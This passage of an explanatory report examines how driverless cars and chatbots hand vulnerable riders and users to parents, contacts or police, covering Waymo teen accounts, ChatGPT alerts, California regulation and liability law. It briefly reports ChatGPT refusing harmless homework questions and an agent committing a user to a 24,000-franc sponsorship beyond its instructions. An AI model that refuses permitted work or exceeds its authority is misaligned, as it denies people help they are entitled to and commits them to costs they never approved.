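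More than 150 people commented on the police department's post about the incident, and some questioned whether Waymo should have delivered riders to the police. Neuman (2026) covered the same worry in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. The worry matters beyond this case because a drunk 17-year-old who thinks a robotaxi may take her to the police could instead get into a drunk friend's car, where she would be in far more danger.

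The police said the teenagers were not locked in and could have left. This matters because a company that locks people in a car until officers come is detaining them without the training or legal duties of a police force. For the woman with dementia, however, an unlocked door is one of the main dangers. The same door rule can't work for every passenger, so somebody has to specify beforehand which passengers shouldn't get out alone.

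Waymo made at least two decisions, to stop the car and to call the police. The case for stopping is stronger, because it prevented anyone from falling out of a moving car. The call was defensible while staff believed the gun might be real. If they had been able to see it was a toy, a parent would have been a better recipient than an officer, assuming the company had a parent's number. Whether the two should have been riding alone is a separate question under California's rules on minors.

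### Who hears from ChatGPT

A chatbot can't keep anybody in a car, so its main fallback is to alert someone. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a system that alerts parents about teenagers, and its *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes one that alerts a person whom an adult user has chosen.

| | Alert to a parent | Alert to a trusted contact |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Teenagers with a linked account | Adults who choose to set it up |
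| Who receives it | One linked parent or guardian | One adult, who must accept within a week |
| Trigger | Signs of serious self-harm risk, or a ban over violent conversations; eating disorders since August 2026 | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern |
| Who reviews it | Software, then a small trained team | Software, then a small trained team |
| What the recipient learns | What OpenAI detected, any action on the account, and where to find help | That suicide came up in a worrying way, and how to offer support |
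| What stays private | The conversation | The conversation |

Before the human review, ChatGPT tells an adult user that it may notify her trusted contact, so she has a chance to call that person herself. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets a target of less than an hour for the review and acknowledges that an alert may not reflect what the user is experiencing.

The contact has to accept the role, but doesn't become responsible for the user's safety by receiving an alert. The sample alert includes the words "You're not responsible for keeping them safe", which is fair to a friend who has no training and may be asleep. Each user can have only one contact, and OpenAI describes no step in which the contact confirms having seen the message. If the contact has left their phone at home, no one else is named to receive the alert.

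The contact must also be in place before the crisis. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), someone already in crisis may find the feature hard to set up, and more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

### Missing alerts and false ones

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the parental alerts between July and September 2026. In its report *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played four characters who openly discussed suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from less than five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

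OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some test accounts had been linked longer than that and others hadn't, but Common Sense Media doesn't say how many of each. Even if only five had been linked long enough, a system that caught half of such conversations would miss all five only about 3% of the time. So the delay may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

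Longer tests produced some alerts. Before the new teenage version launched in August, one account sent 990 prompts over several weeks, and its linked parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts and produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, but dividing two by 251 wouldn't give a detection rate, because nobody would want a separate alert for every message in a conversation. A more worrying problem is that neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was an hour old or a day old.

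OpenAI says the slow linking helps avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. A representative told Tech Times UK that checking a parent's identity can take several hours, and that alerts should then arrive within one hour (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). The checks are sensible, since a stranger who received these alerts would learn when a child was most vulnerable. But the teenager still needs help during these checks. ChatGPT can suggest a crisis line at any time, though Common Sense Media found that after the launch the chatbot missed more than a quarter of the cases that warranted a referral.

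The alerts also cover only some kinds of danger. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) used a child's account to raise seven kinds of risky topic. Parents sometimes received alerts about physical harm, pornography and health, but never about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware. OpenAI hadn't promised alerts about fraud, so this is mostly a limit of the design. But a child also needs an adult when a stranger is persuading them to send money. ChatGPT also often refused harmless homework questions without telling parents. The prompts came from an AI model rather than real children, so it's hard to say how common any of this is at home.

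There seem to be no published figures on false alarms. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists other missing numbers, including how many families have linked accounts and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. HLTH (2025), a health industry outlet, reported that OpenAI would rather alert parents unnecessarily than miss a real emergency. That preference is reasonable if a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation.

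For some teenagers, alerting a parent would make things worse. One of the test characters, Amara, is 14 and lives with an abusive father, and a tester playing one of the four characters warned that contacting "my dad" would put her in danger. Under the decision rule, the father is the verified recipient but may still be the wrong one. A reviewer who reads such a conversation could alert another adult, such as a school counsellor, but OpenAI's system allows only one linked parent or guardian, so the reviewer has nobody else on file. Letting teenagers and parents name a second adult when they link their accounts would be an easy improvement.

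### The police as the default recipient

If an agent can't reach anyone it knows, the police are an obvious choice. They answer the phone all night, can check who people are, and have legal powers to look after a lost child or enter a house. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* says the company was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if someone's life is in immediate danger and it can't reach a parent. That is reasonable as a last resort.

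Calling the police is a worse choice as the first fallback after an unanswered call. A person with dementia may not understand an officer's instructions, and an officer who doesn't know about the dementia may mistake this for defiance. A teenager may get a police record for something his mother would have dealt with by taking away his phone. A relative in the country illegally may be afraid to collect a child from a police station, just as some parents of migrant children may be afraid to come forward as sponsors.

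A report of a gun raises the danger further. In November 2014, a police officer in Cleveland shot and killed Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old who had been playing with a toy gun. The man who called 911 had said the gun was probably fake and the person holding it was probably a juvenile, but the dispatcher didn't tell the officers. An agent that reports "what looks like a gun" should also report how unsure it is and that the riders may be children. It should then keep a line open to the officers, as Waymo did, so that the warning doesn't depend on one dispatcher passing it on.

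Calling the police also costs the company almost nothing, while a staffed waiting room or a companion on call costs money every day, even when nobody needs it. Without outside pressure, companies may rely on the police for problems they could solve themselves. A regulator could require each company to publish how many riders it passes to the police and why, which would at least show whether this is happening.

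The right recipient depends on the problem. An ill passenger needs an ambulance, a lost or confused one needs someone to sit with her, and the police are the right choice when someone is violent or a crime is under way. For the trip home from the clinic, the agent could try the daughter, then her brother, then the friend. If none of them answers, it could take the woman back to the clinic before it closes, or to a care home that has agreed to receive her overnight. If the police have to come, the agent should remain responsible for the woman until an officer accepts her, and should keep calling her daughter.

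## Driverless cars that carry children without an adult

Waymo already sells a trip much like the one home from the clinic, except that the passenger is a teenager. In eight American metropolitan areas, a 13-year-old can order one of its driverless cars and ride alone. In California, Waymo's account holders must be at least 18, but minors have still ridden alone, and the company is in a dispute over whether this broke the rules.

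### What a teen account includes

Waymo launched teen accounts in Phoenix in the summer of 2025 and added Nashville in September 2026. At that point, it offered rides to minors only in those two places, according to Williams in *Local Waymo service now available to teens ages 13-17*. On 2 December it extended the accounts to Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando, San Antonio and Tampa, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 in *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026).

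Each Waymo teen account covers one teenager aged 13 to 17 and links to a parent's or guardian's account. The teenager can then order a car anywhere in Waymo's local service area. Byrom (2026) reported in *Waymo Launches New Teen Program In Nashville* that parents can follow the trip live and support agents can help during it. Hauser (2026) reported in *Parents weigh in on new Waymo teen account* that the rides require parental permission. A parent apparently gives this permission once for the account rather than for each trip.

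A teenager can also bring up to three friends of about the same age. The parent who linked the account can agree to the trip for their own child but has no authority over the friends, whose parents may not know their children are in a driverless car. Waymo could ask each friend to join the trip from their own account. This would be inconvenient for a trip to the cinema, but if the car broke down, the support agent would know which parents to call.

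Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026. If teenagers took only 1% of them, that would be 5,000 rides a week, and a fault that affected one in 10,000 of those rides would happen about once every two weeks.

### Who meets the teenager

Neither Byrom's short account of the safeguards nor the 中财网 article mentions a check on who meets the teenager at the destination. Waymo may have one, since news reports can leave out features. But a teenager who orders her own car also chooses where it goes, so there is often no one a parent could name in advance to meet her.

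In effect, the teenager is her own recipient. This makes sense for most 16-year-olds, who already walk home from the bus stop without an adult meeting them. Unlike the woman with dementia, she can partly supervise the trip herself. If the car stops at the wrong house, she can notice, refuse to get out, and ring her father.

A younger or more anxious child may need a named adult to meet him, as airlines require. Live tracking provides some of the same protection if a parent is watching, but a parent in a meeting may not look at the map until an hour later. Tracking can show that the car reached the right address, but not whether the child went inside or who let him in.

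The car could do some of this monitoring itself by messaging the parent if it stops early or if a door opens away from the booked destination. The parent could also require a named person to meet the car and enter a code, with a fallback if nobody comes. These features would cost more than a map on a phone, but they would also make the service usable for the woman going home from the clinic.

Changes of destination need similar care. Waymo now lets riders move the drop-off point during a trip, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter approving the company's latest safety plan in California. This is convenient for adults, but a 13-year-old might change the address because an older friend, or a stranger on the phone, told him to. The car could accept addresses from a list his parents have approved and ask one of them about any other.

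### Chartering a car or riding in one

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry paying passengers. Among the conditions the CPUC set in Decision 20-11-046 for charging for driverless rides is that the service is "available only to be chartered by adults 18 years and older", as worded in the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), which sets out the issues in a complaint against Waymo.

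The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) filed the complaint on 27 March 2026, through its state council and three local branches. It alleges that Waymo violated the decision by carrying unaccompanied minors. Some SEIU members drive for ride-hailing companies, and the union says Waymo's conduct takes business from them and endangers members and their children. It wants financial penalties, further requirements for driverless services, and the suspension of Waymo's permit.

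In its answer on 28 May, Waymo admitted that people had used its service to transport unaccompanied minors, but denied that the rides were unlawful. It argued that the decision prohibits minors from chartering (here, ordering) a car, but not from riding in one that an adult has ordered.

The wording supports Waymo, because the condition covers who charters the car and doesn't mention who rides in it. Some history also supports Waymo, which holds the same general type of permit as a limousine company. The CPUC has known since at least 1990 that limousines sometimes carry unaccompanied minors, especially to school proms. Uber pointed this out in a 2016 filing, which SEIU included in its *Appendix to Complaint* (2026).

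The CPUC has described the rule more broadly, however. In August 2025 it opened a *rulemaking*, a proceeding to write new rules, that covers unaccompanied minors among other subjects (CPUC, 2025). A draft of the opening order, *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules*, mentions news reports of parents putting children in driverless cars alone, a practice it describes as "explicitly disallowed" by existing regulations and by the companies' own terms of service.

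Waymo used similar language in January 2026, four months before it answered the complaint, when it asked the CPUC to "lift the prohibition on the transportation of unaccompanied minors" (Waymo, 2026). That wording conflicts with Waymo's current argument that no such prohibition exists. It isn't conclusive, though, because Waymo may have borrowed the phrase "prohibition on the transportation of unaccompanied minors" from the draft order, which had asked companies whether to change the prohibition.

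Waymo's reading would also have the odd result that a father could put his five-year-old in a driverless car alone without breaking the rule, because the rule would concern only the person who orders the car. The father has authority over the trip, but the child can't cope with a wrong address or a breakdown. The CPUC may have written "chartered" because it assumed that the person who ordered a driverless car would also be in it. The union therefore probably has the better argument about the rule's purpose, though Waymo probably has the better one about its wording.

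Waymo also argues that the union has no right to complain, because ride-hailing drivers have themselves carried minors in violation of CPUC rules. The commission will consider whether the union's members did so. Such violations might weaken the union's right to bring the case, but they wouldn't make children in driverless cars any safer.

Waymo said the case didn't need a hearing because no important facts were in dispute. The union wanted a hearing on whether Waymo had taken all reasonable measures to keep unaccompanied minors out of its cars. Commissioner Christine Harada left the choice to the administrative law judge, Leah Goldberg, and reserved 19 November for a possible hearing. Under Harada's schedule, opening briefs are due on 7 December 2026 and replies on 23 December. The judge then has 60 days to decide, so a decision would be due by late February 2027.

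Even a clear win for the union would not settle how a company should carry a child safely. A complaint deals with past conduct, so the judge could decide that Waymo should not have carried these children. According to the CPUC memo, new rules have to come from a separate proceeding.

### How Waymo tries to find children in its cars

In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it prevented unaccompanied minors from riding. Waymo described age requirements at sign-up, ways to detect minors in the car and respond, and penalties for account holders who break its terms of service. It also described what it does after it identifies a child, but the CPUC letter doesn't give the details.

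An age requirement at sign-up can stop a 15-year-old from opening her own account if Waymo checks the age she gives, but it can't stop her mother, who is over 18, from ordering a car for her. Account penalties may deter the mother, but only after Waymo has noticed such a ride. Of these measures, only detection in the car involves checking the passenger.

Checking riders' ages by camera is hard to do well. A six-year-old may be easy to distinguish from an adult, but a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look much the same. If Waymo stops only riders who clearly look like children, it will miss most older teenagers, but if it stops everyone who might be 17, it will annoy many adult students. Since a 17-year-old can usually look after herself and a six-year-old can't, it makes sense to set the system to catch nearly all young children and accept more mistakes with older ones.

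Waymo then has to decide what to do with the child. In its 2016 filing, Uber considered a driver who accepts a trip, finds a minor waiting alone, and worries about the neighbourhood or the time of night. Uber thought the driver could reasonably complete the trip and report it afterwards, and it didn't want to discourage this by punishing drivers who reported themselves. The same reasoning applies to a driverless car, since ending the trip would enforce the rule but leave the child on an unfamiliar pavement. Usually it would be better to finish the ride, tell the adult who ordered it, and deal with the account the next day.

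CPUC staff approved Waymo's safety plan on 14 August. The approval let the company expand into more of Northern and Southern California and use a new vehicle, the Ojai. Staff only had to decide whether the plan covered everything the CPUC's rules require. They found that it did, and that Waymo's answers about minors were responsive to their questions. They didn't report any test of the safeguards, or how many children Waymo had found.

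Nobody challenged the safeguards during the review. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee had protested against the original application, but over blocked trolley tracks, taxi drivers' jobs and local control. When Waymo added its information about minors, staff allowed ten days for protests and received none. They received eight letters of support, including some from groups for blind people and older people. Those groups have good reason to want more driverless cars, since many of their members can't drive.

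The two 15-year-olds whom Waymo handed to the police in San Mateo took their ride in July, after Waymo described its safeguards but before the approval. The ride suggests that noticing a problem in the car is easier than deciding what to do about it, though one ride can't show how often the safeguards fail.

### What the rules for human drivers leave out

Until recently, the big ride-hailing companies didn't accept unaccompanied minors in California. In 2016 filings, Uber and Lyft told the CPUC that riders had to be at least 18 unless an adult came with them, and Uber said it had no plans to offer rides aimed at minors. In Decision 24-12-004, the CPUC set new requirements for human-driven services that carry unaccompanied minors. The 2025 draft order suggested that many of these requirements could also apply to driverless cars, with some changes.

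| Requirement for human-driven rides | What it could mean without a driver |
|---|---|
| Background checks | No driver to check, but remote agents and roadside crews may deal with the child |
| Driver training | No direct equivalent; the company could train its remote and roadside staff |
| Live tracking for parents | The same, and Waymo's teen accounts elsewhere already offer it |
| Safe pick-up and drop-off | Software can choose a safe kerb, but nobody can walk the child to the door |
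| Data reports to the CPUC | The same, with incidents on children's rides counted separately |

A driver alone with a child could harm her, which is partly why background checks exist. A driverless car removes that danger, along with the safeguard a driver provides. Waymo made a related point in January about rides shared by strangers, noting that a driver can also pose risks. Some parents may reasonably prefer a car without a driver.

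A good driver notices things that nobody asked him to look for. He can see that a house is dark, that a boy doesn't recognise the man coming down the path, or that a girl has started to cry, and he can wait two minutes without consulting anyone. Lyft's 2016 filing describes a simpler check, in which drivers ask each rider's name and compare it with the name in the app, which also shows the account holder's picture. A driverless car can ask for a name too, but it would need a camera and either good software or an attentive remote agent to notice that a child seemed unsure about the answer.

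The drop-off is therefore the hardest requirement to carry over. If the 2024 rules rely on the driver to judge whether a child has arrived safely, a driverless company needs someone else to make that judgement. The draft order asks whether companies should have support staff only for minors' rides, which seems sensible, at least at the end of the trip. A staff member who checks the kerb for ten seconds before the door opens could cover many cars in an hour, and would help a young child more than one who waits for her to press a button.

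### Waymo's case for carrying teenagers in California

In January, Waymo asked the CPUC to let it carry riders aged 14 to 17 with their parents' permission, and to decide this before the other subjects in the rulemaking. Waymo cited strong public interest and said the service would be like the one in Phoenix. By September, however, it was accepting 13-year-olds in Nashville.

Waymo argues mainly that a minor alone in a driverless car faces much the same risks as a minor alone on a bus or with a ride-hailing driver, both of which are legal in some form. The company accepts that driverless-car companies should follow the 2024 rules, except those specific to drivers, and should describe their measures in the safety plans they already submit.

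The comparison between a driverless car and a bus is fairly persuasive for a 16-year-old, who may otherwise wait at a dark stop or accept a lift from a friend who has just passed his driving test. It is weaker for younger children, because a bus has a driver, usually carries other passengers and follows a fixed route. A driverless car can take a child to any address in the service area, and there may be no adult within sight when she arrives.

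Waymo also asked the CPUC to let each company set its own minimum age. Waymo proposes a minimum of 14 for its own service, but a competitor could then offer rides to eight-year-olds if staff accepted its safety plan. The decision to admit 13-year-olds elsewhere shows how easily a company can change its limit. A fixed age is crude, since some 12-year-olds are more capable than some 15-year-olds, but parents and companies both have reasons to overestimate what a child can manage. One compromise would be a minimum age for riding alone and a lower one for trips on which a named adult meets the car.

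The CPUC also asked about staff. Waymo said it should not have to submit training materials, because officials can request them when necessary. The CPUC also asked whether to require background checks for employees who may meet a minor in person, such as those who recover a stranded car. Waymo's answer doesn't mention these checks. If the CPUC applied background checks only to drivers, an employee who hadn't been checked could open the door for a child at the roadside.

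Waymo also opposed a required response time for customer support, arguing that staffing needs change as a fleet grows and that a fixed standard would limit its flexibility. Response time matters more when the rider is a minor, because the support agent may be the only adult who can quickly help a 14-year-old who thinks somebody is following her. The CPUC could set a standard only for minors' rides and let Waymo decide how fast to answer other riders.

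A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows why response times need testing when many cars need help at once. When traffic lights fail, Waymo's cars treat a junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. By about 5 p.m., there were so many requests that responses took longer than usual, and some cars waited at junctions. Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. The cars resumed driving on their own after more than 96% of these stops, but people had to move them after the rest, at most about 60 stops.

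The figures include stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and Waymo didn't report how many of the cars had passengers. It has since changed its software to reduce such requests and to warn staff sooner. But a blackout could also delay help for riders, because many people may call at once. Waymo tells riders in a stuck car to stay seated with their seatbelts on, but lets them leave if they think that's best. A 14-year-old at a dark junction may not judge well whether to leave. A support team could answer minors' calls first and ring their parents at the same time.

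The CPUC hasn't settled any of this. In April 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker asked what extra qualifications, reporting and safety protocols a driverless car should need to carry an unaccompanied minor. On 4 September he proposed a ruling, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), on exemptions, permits, airports and other administrative matters. It leaves minors to a later decision, which doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. In November, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The commission may have become more cautious since then.

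### Would checking ID help?

In a 2016 filing to the CPUC, Uber argued against asking every rider for ID to keep out unaccompanied minors. The CPUC was considering how human-driven services should enforce their own ban on minors. Uber objected that the checks would compromise privacy, because a licence shows the driver a rider's full name, home address and date of birth. It added that many adults have no ID to show. Uber cited a 2006 study from the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, which found that as many as 11% of American citizens had no government-issued photo ID. Those without it were more likely to be older, poorer or from a minority group. Uber also complained that the CPUC didn't ask limousine companies for the same checks.

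Privacy is a strong objection to showing an ID card to a driver, who may remember where a young woman lives, but it is a weaker objection when there is no driver. A rider could prove her age to the company once, and some digital licences can confirm that a person is over 18 without revealing her address. The company might still keep a scan of her card, which could be stolen, so it should store only the result of the check.

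According to the same filing, Uber already suspended an account if it had reason to think the holder was a minor, and restored it only when the holder sent photo ID showing they were 18 or older. So its objection was to checking everyone's ID, and the number of people a check excludes depends heavily on whom the company asks.

Suppose a company carries 100,000 riders, of whom 1,000 are children riding alone. Its cameras flag 80% of the children and wrongly flag 2% of the adults. Suppose also that 11% of adults have no ID, and that no child has a convincing fake ID.

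| Who must show ID | Checks | Adults refused for lack of ID | Children who still ride alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Riders whom the camera flags | 2,780 | 218 | 200 |
| Everyone, on every ride | 100,000 | 10,890 | 0 |

Checking only the flagged riders finds most of the children while refusing about one-fiftieth as many adults. The true number of refusals might be even lower, because a camera shouldn't flag the older people in Uber's argument. But if the software tends to underestimate the age of one ethnic group, adults in that group will have to prove their age more often, and those without ID will be refused rides that other adults would get. The company should measure this bias before it relies on the camera, and offer another way to prove age, such as a video call with an agent.

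A single check at sign-up would be cheaper and less intrusive than any of these, but it would miss a child whose father orders the car from his own account, because the father is over 18 and his licence is genuine. Detecting the child requires checking the passenger.

Uber's objections are weaker when the person showing ID is meeting a child. A parent chooses that person and can tell them in advance what to bring. If the child's grandmother has no licence, the car could instead identify her from a recent photograph provided by her daughter. The car already has her address, so she wouldn't have to reveal it.

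## Who is liable when a handoff goes wrong

A regulator can decide whether a driverless car may take the woman home, but a court usually decides who pays if she is hurt. Suppose the car had opened its door to the neighbour at 16:31. He tapped "I accept" on its screen and walked her indoors. Nobody had told him about the stove, so he went home. An hour later she tried to cook and badly burned her arm. She may have a claim against the neighbour, her daughter, the clinic or several companies, and each can blame another.

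### Why agency law fits badly

Under agency law, a human agent acting within his authority can commit his principal, the person he acts for, to a contract. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work. This rule, called *vicarious liability*, applies only if a person was at fault.

Software isn't a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of senior lawyers and academics chaired by a judge, addressed this in a 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, because the AI can't be liable itself. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. The statement doesn't bind courts, though judges will probably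 consider it.

Agency law also treats each relationship as one between a single principal and a single agent. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers and tool providers all shape what an AI agent does for its user. For example, the car company decides how the door works, even though the daughter can tell the car whom to meet.

The principal may be unable to appoint an agent. Under the California Family Code, a minor can't "give a delegation of power". An adult who has lost capacity generally can't appoint an agent either, although a durable power of attorney she signed earlier remains valid. The woman with dementia never chose the agent that booked her car, so it would be odd to hold her responsible for its mistakes.

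The law fits absent people better because they can choose an agent before they leave, but the agent may still exceed its instructions. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) retells how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

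Applying the rules for human agents to AI could also reward carelessness. A principal's liability for a human agent's wrongs depends partly on how much the principal controls the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that companies might therefore escape liability by not controlling their software. It cites Ayres and Balkin, who argue that replacing a human agent with an AI shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care.

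### From the neighbour to the model developer

Most claims would therefore rely on negligence. The woman would have to show that somebody owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the burn.

The neighbour had no general duty to help, but someone who takes charge of a helpless person must usually take reasonable care of her. His tap on the screen is evidence that he took charge. His best defence is that nobody told him she couldn't be left alone with the stove. If he had read a warning about this and gone home anyway, the case against him would be much stronger.

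The car company is a more obvious target, because its car released her to someone who wasn't the named recipient. It might reply that the *operator*, the company that runs the daughter's agent, never sent the recipient's name. The operator might reply that the model left the name out. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes companies in this position as a "squeezed middle", caught between their customers and the firms that supply their models.

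Long chains of agents make liability harder to assign. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that when one company's agent selects another's during a task, no human has chosen that combination. The harm may come from how the agents interact, even if neither would have caused it alone.

Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further along the chain. But a developer that sells a model specifically for escorting patients would find it hard to argue that wrongly releasing a patient was unforeseeable. According to Pinsent Masons, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable when it acts on its own. The taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate act usually doesn't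 relieve a careless adult of responsibility (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*).

The clinic may be liable even if it was careful. In England, hospitals owe patients a *non-delegable duty*, which means they remain responsible for treatment that they pay someone else to provide. In the taskforce's example, a hospital trust that uses a faulty diagnostic tool can't escape liability by blaming the tool's developer. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) notes that such duties are rare. In the leading case, *Woodland v Essex* (2013), a girl was injured in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court had in mind patients, children and other vulnerable people who are in the defendant's care and can't control how the defendant does its job.

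That describes the woman well, but the journey home may not be part of her treatment. If the clinic arranged the car when it discharged her, a court might extend the duty until she got home. Here the daughter's agent booked the car, so the clinic has a more plausible argument that its duty ended when the woman left.

The daughter could be liable if she chose an unsuitable service or ignored its warnings. Yao would check the agent's log to find where the agent departed from the task the daughter authorised, which was a trip that ended with her mother in her care. The companies should bear more of the responsibility if the log shows that the car chose the neighbour by itself, but much of the blame stays with the daughter if it shows that she typed "anyone at the house is fine".

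Several parties may have contributed to the burn, even if no single mistake was necessary or enough to cause it. English law can then accept proof that each party's breach of duty "materially contributed" to the harm. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this shouldn't apply to AI.

### Air Canada's chatbot and California's new rule

The best-known decision about a company's responsibility for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

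Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal treated this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It found the airline responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

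This was a small claim about a misleading statement, heard by a tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt won by showing reasonable reliance on the chatbot's answer. The case would help the daughter if the clinic's chatbot had promised that a nurse would ride in the car. It is less useful to her mother, who didn't rely on any statement.

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, anyone sued for harm from AI that they "developed, modified, or used" can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added the section, which has applied since January 2026. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases of chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves as one reason for it.

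The car company therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the car decided to open its own door. The daughter also "used" AI, so she can't rely on that defence either. The company can still argue that the burn was unforeseeable, that the open door didn't cause it, or that the neighbour or daughter was partly at fault. As Yao notes, the law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them.

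### Europe's rules from 9 December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software and other products that companies first market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

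A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, other products likely to connect to it, and the needs of the people it is meant for. A car marketed to people with dementia would therefore have to be safe for a passenger who would go with anyone who offered to help her.

A car company that develops its own vehicles or driving software counts as a manufacturer, even if it never sells them. If the model is a defective component, its developer can also be liable, and the woman could then claim the full amount from either company. Neither company can exclude its liability to her by contract. The clinic isn't a manufacturer unless, for example, it substantially modifies the product.

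The neighbour's carelessness doesn't reduce what the companies owe the mother, because he is a third party. The daughter's carelessness doesn't seem to either. The directive allows a reduction for the fault of the injured person or of anyone *for whom she is responsible*, and a mother with dementia isn't responsible for her adult daughter. A child likewise isn't responsible for a parent who typed the wrong address. National law may still let the companies recover some of the money from the careless relative.

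The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover an evening of fear in a stranger's house that causes no recognised illness, and it probably doesn't cover money that the neighbour takes with a stolen bank card. Many of the wrong handoffs that families would most want to prevent therefore lead to no claim under the directive.

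Countries must write these rules into national law, and some are late. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only Hungary had finished and that 13 of the 27 member states had made no significant progress. Finland's draft doesn't let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Germany's generally does.

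### What a missing record costs

Proving a defect is difficult for a woman who can't remember the trip. The European Union's directive helps her in stages.

1. She, or someone legally entitled to act for her, presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The booking, which names her daughter, and the hospital's notes on the burn might be enough.
2. The court orders the car company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
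3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such damage is typical of such a defect.
5. The company can try to disprove either presumption.

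A company that hides its custody record therefore starts from a losing position. The outcome is less clear if the company never kept one, because it only has to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The woman could then use another rule, which applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She would still have to show that a defect, or its link to the burn, was likely. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive", which would make the rule easier to use.

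Even then, a missing record hurts an honest company. If the daughter had approved the neighbour by phone at 16:30, a record of the call might disprove the defect. Without it, the company can offer only its own account. But a company that skipped the check may prefer having no record to having one that shows this. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by making the record a mandatory safety requirement, so that a court could presume a defect if the record were missing.

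Other courts already look unfavourably on gaps in the evidence that a defendant created. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, so the English Court of Appeal judged the evidence of a sailor's deafness generously. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would consider the same approach for a developer that should have recorded certain inputs and didn't. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada produced no evidence of the reduced fare, so the tribunal accepted the figure Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

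### Why partial liability leads to too many handoffs

These rules determine who pays after an injury, but they can also affect how companies design their systems. *The Price of Over-Delegation* (Hoshino, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) models this effect as a game between a regulator and the developers of AI agents.

The regulator first sets a *liability share*, the fraction of the harm from handoffs that developers must bear. The developers then divide a job whose steps run in order. Each boundary they add creates another handoff, which can lose information, add auditing work and make it less clear who is responsible. Developers gain from dividing the work but bear only their share of the resulting harm. Hoshino shows that a single score rises whenever any developer makes a change that benefits itself. Their choices can therefore settle into an equilibrium, in which no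 developer wants to change its choices.

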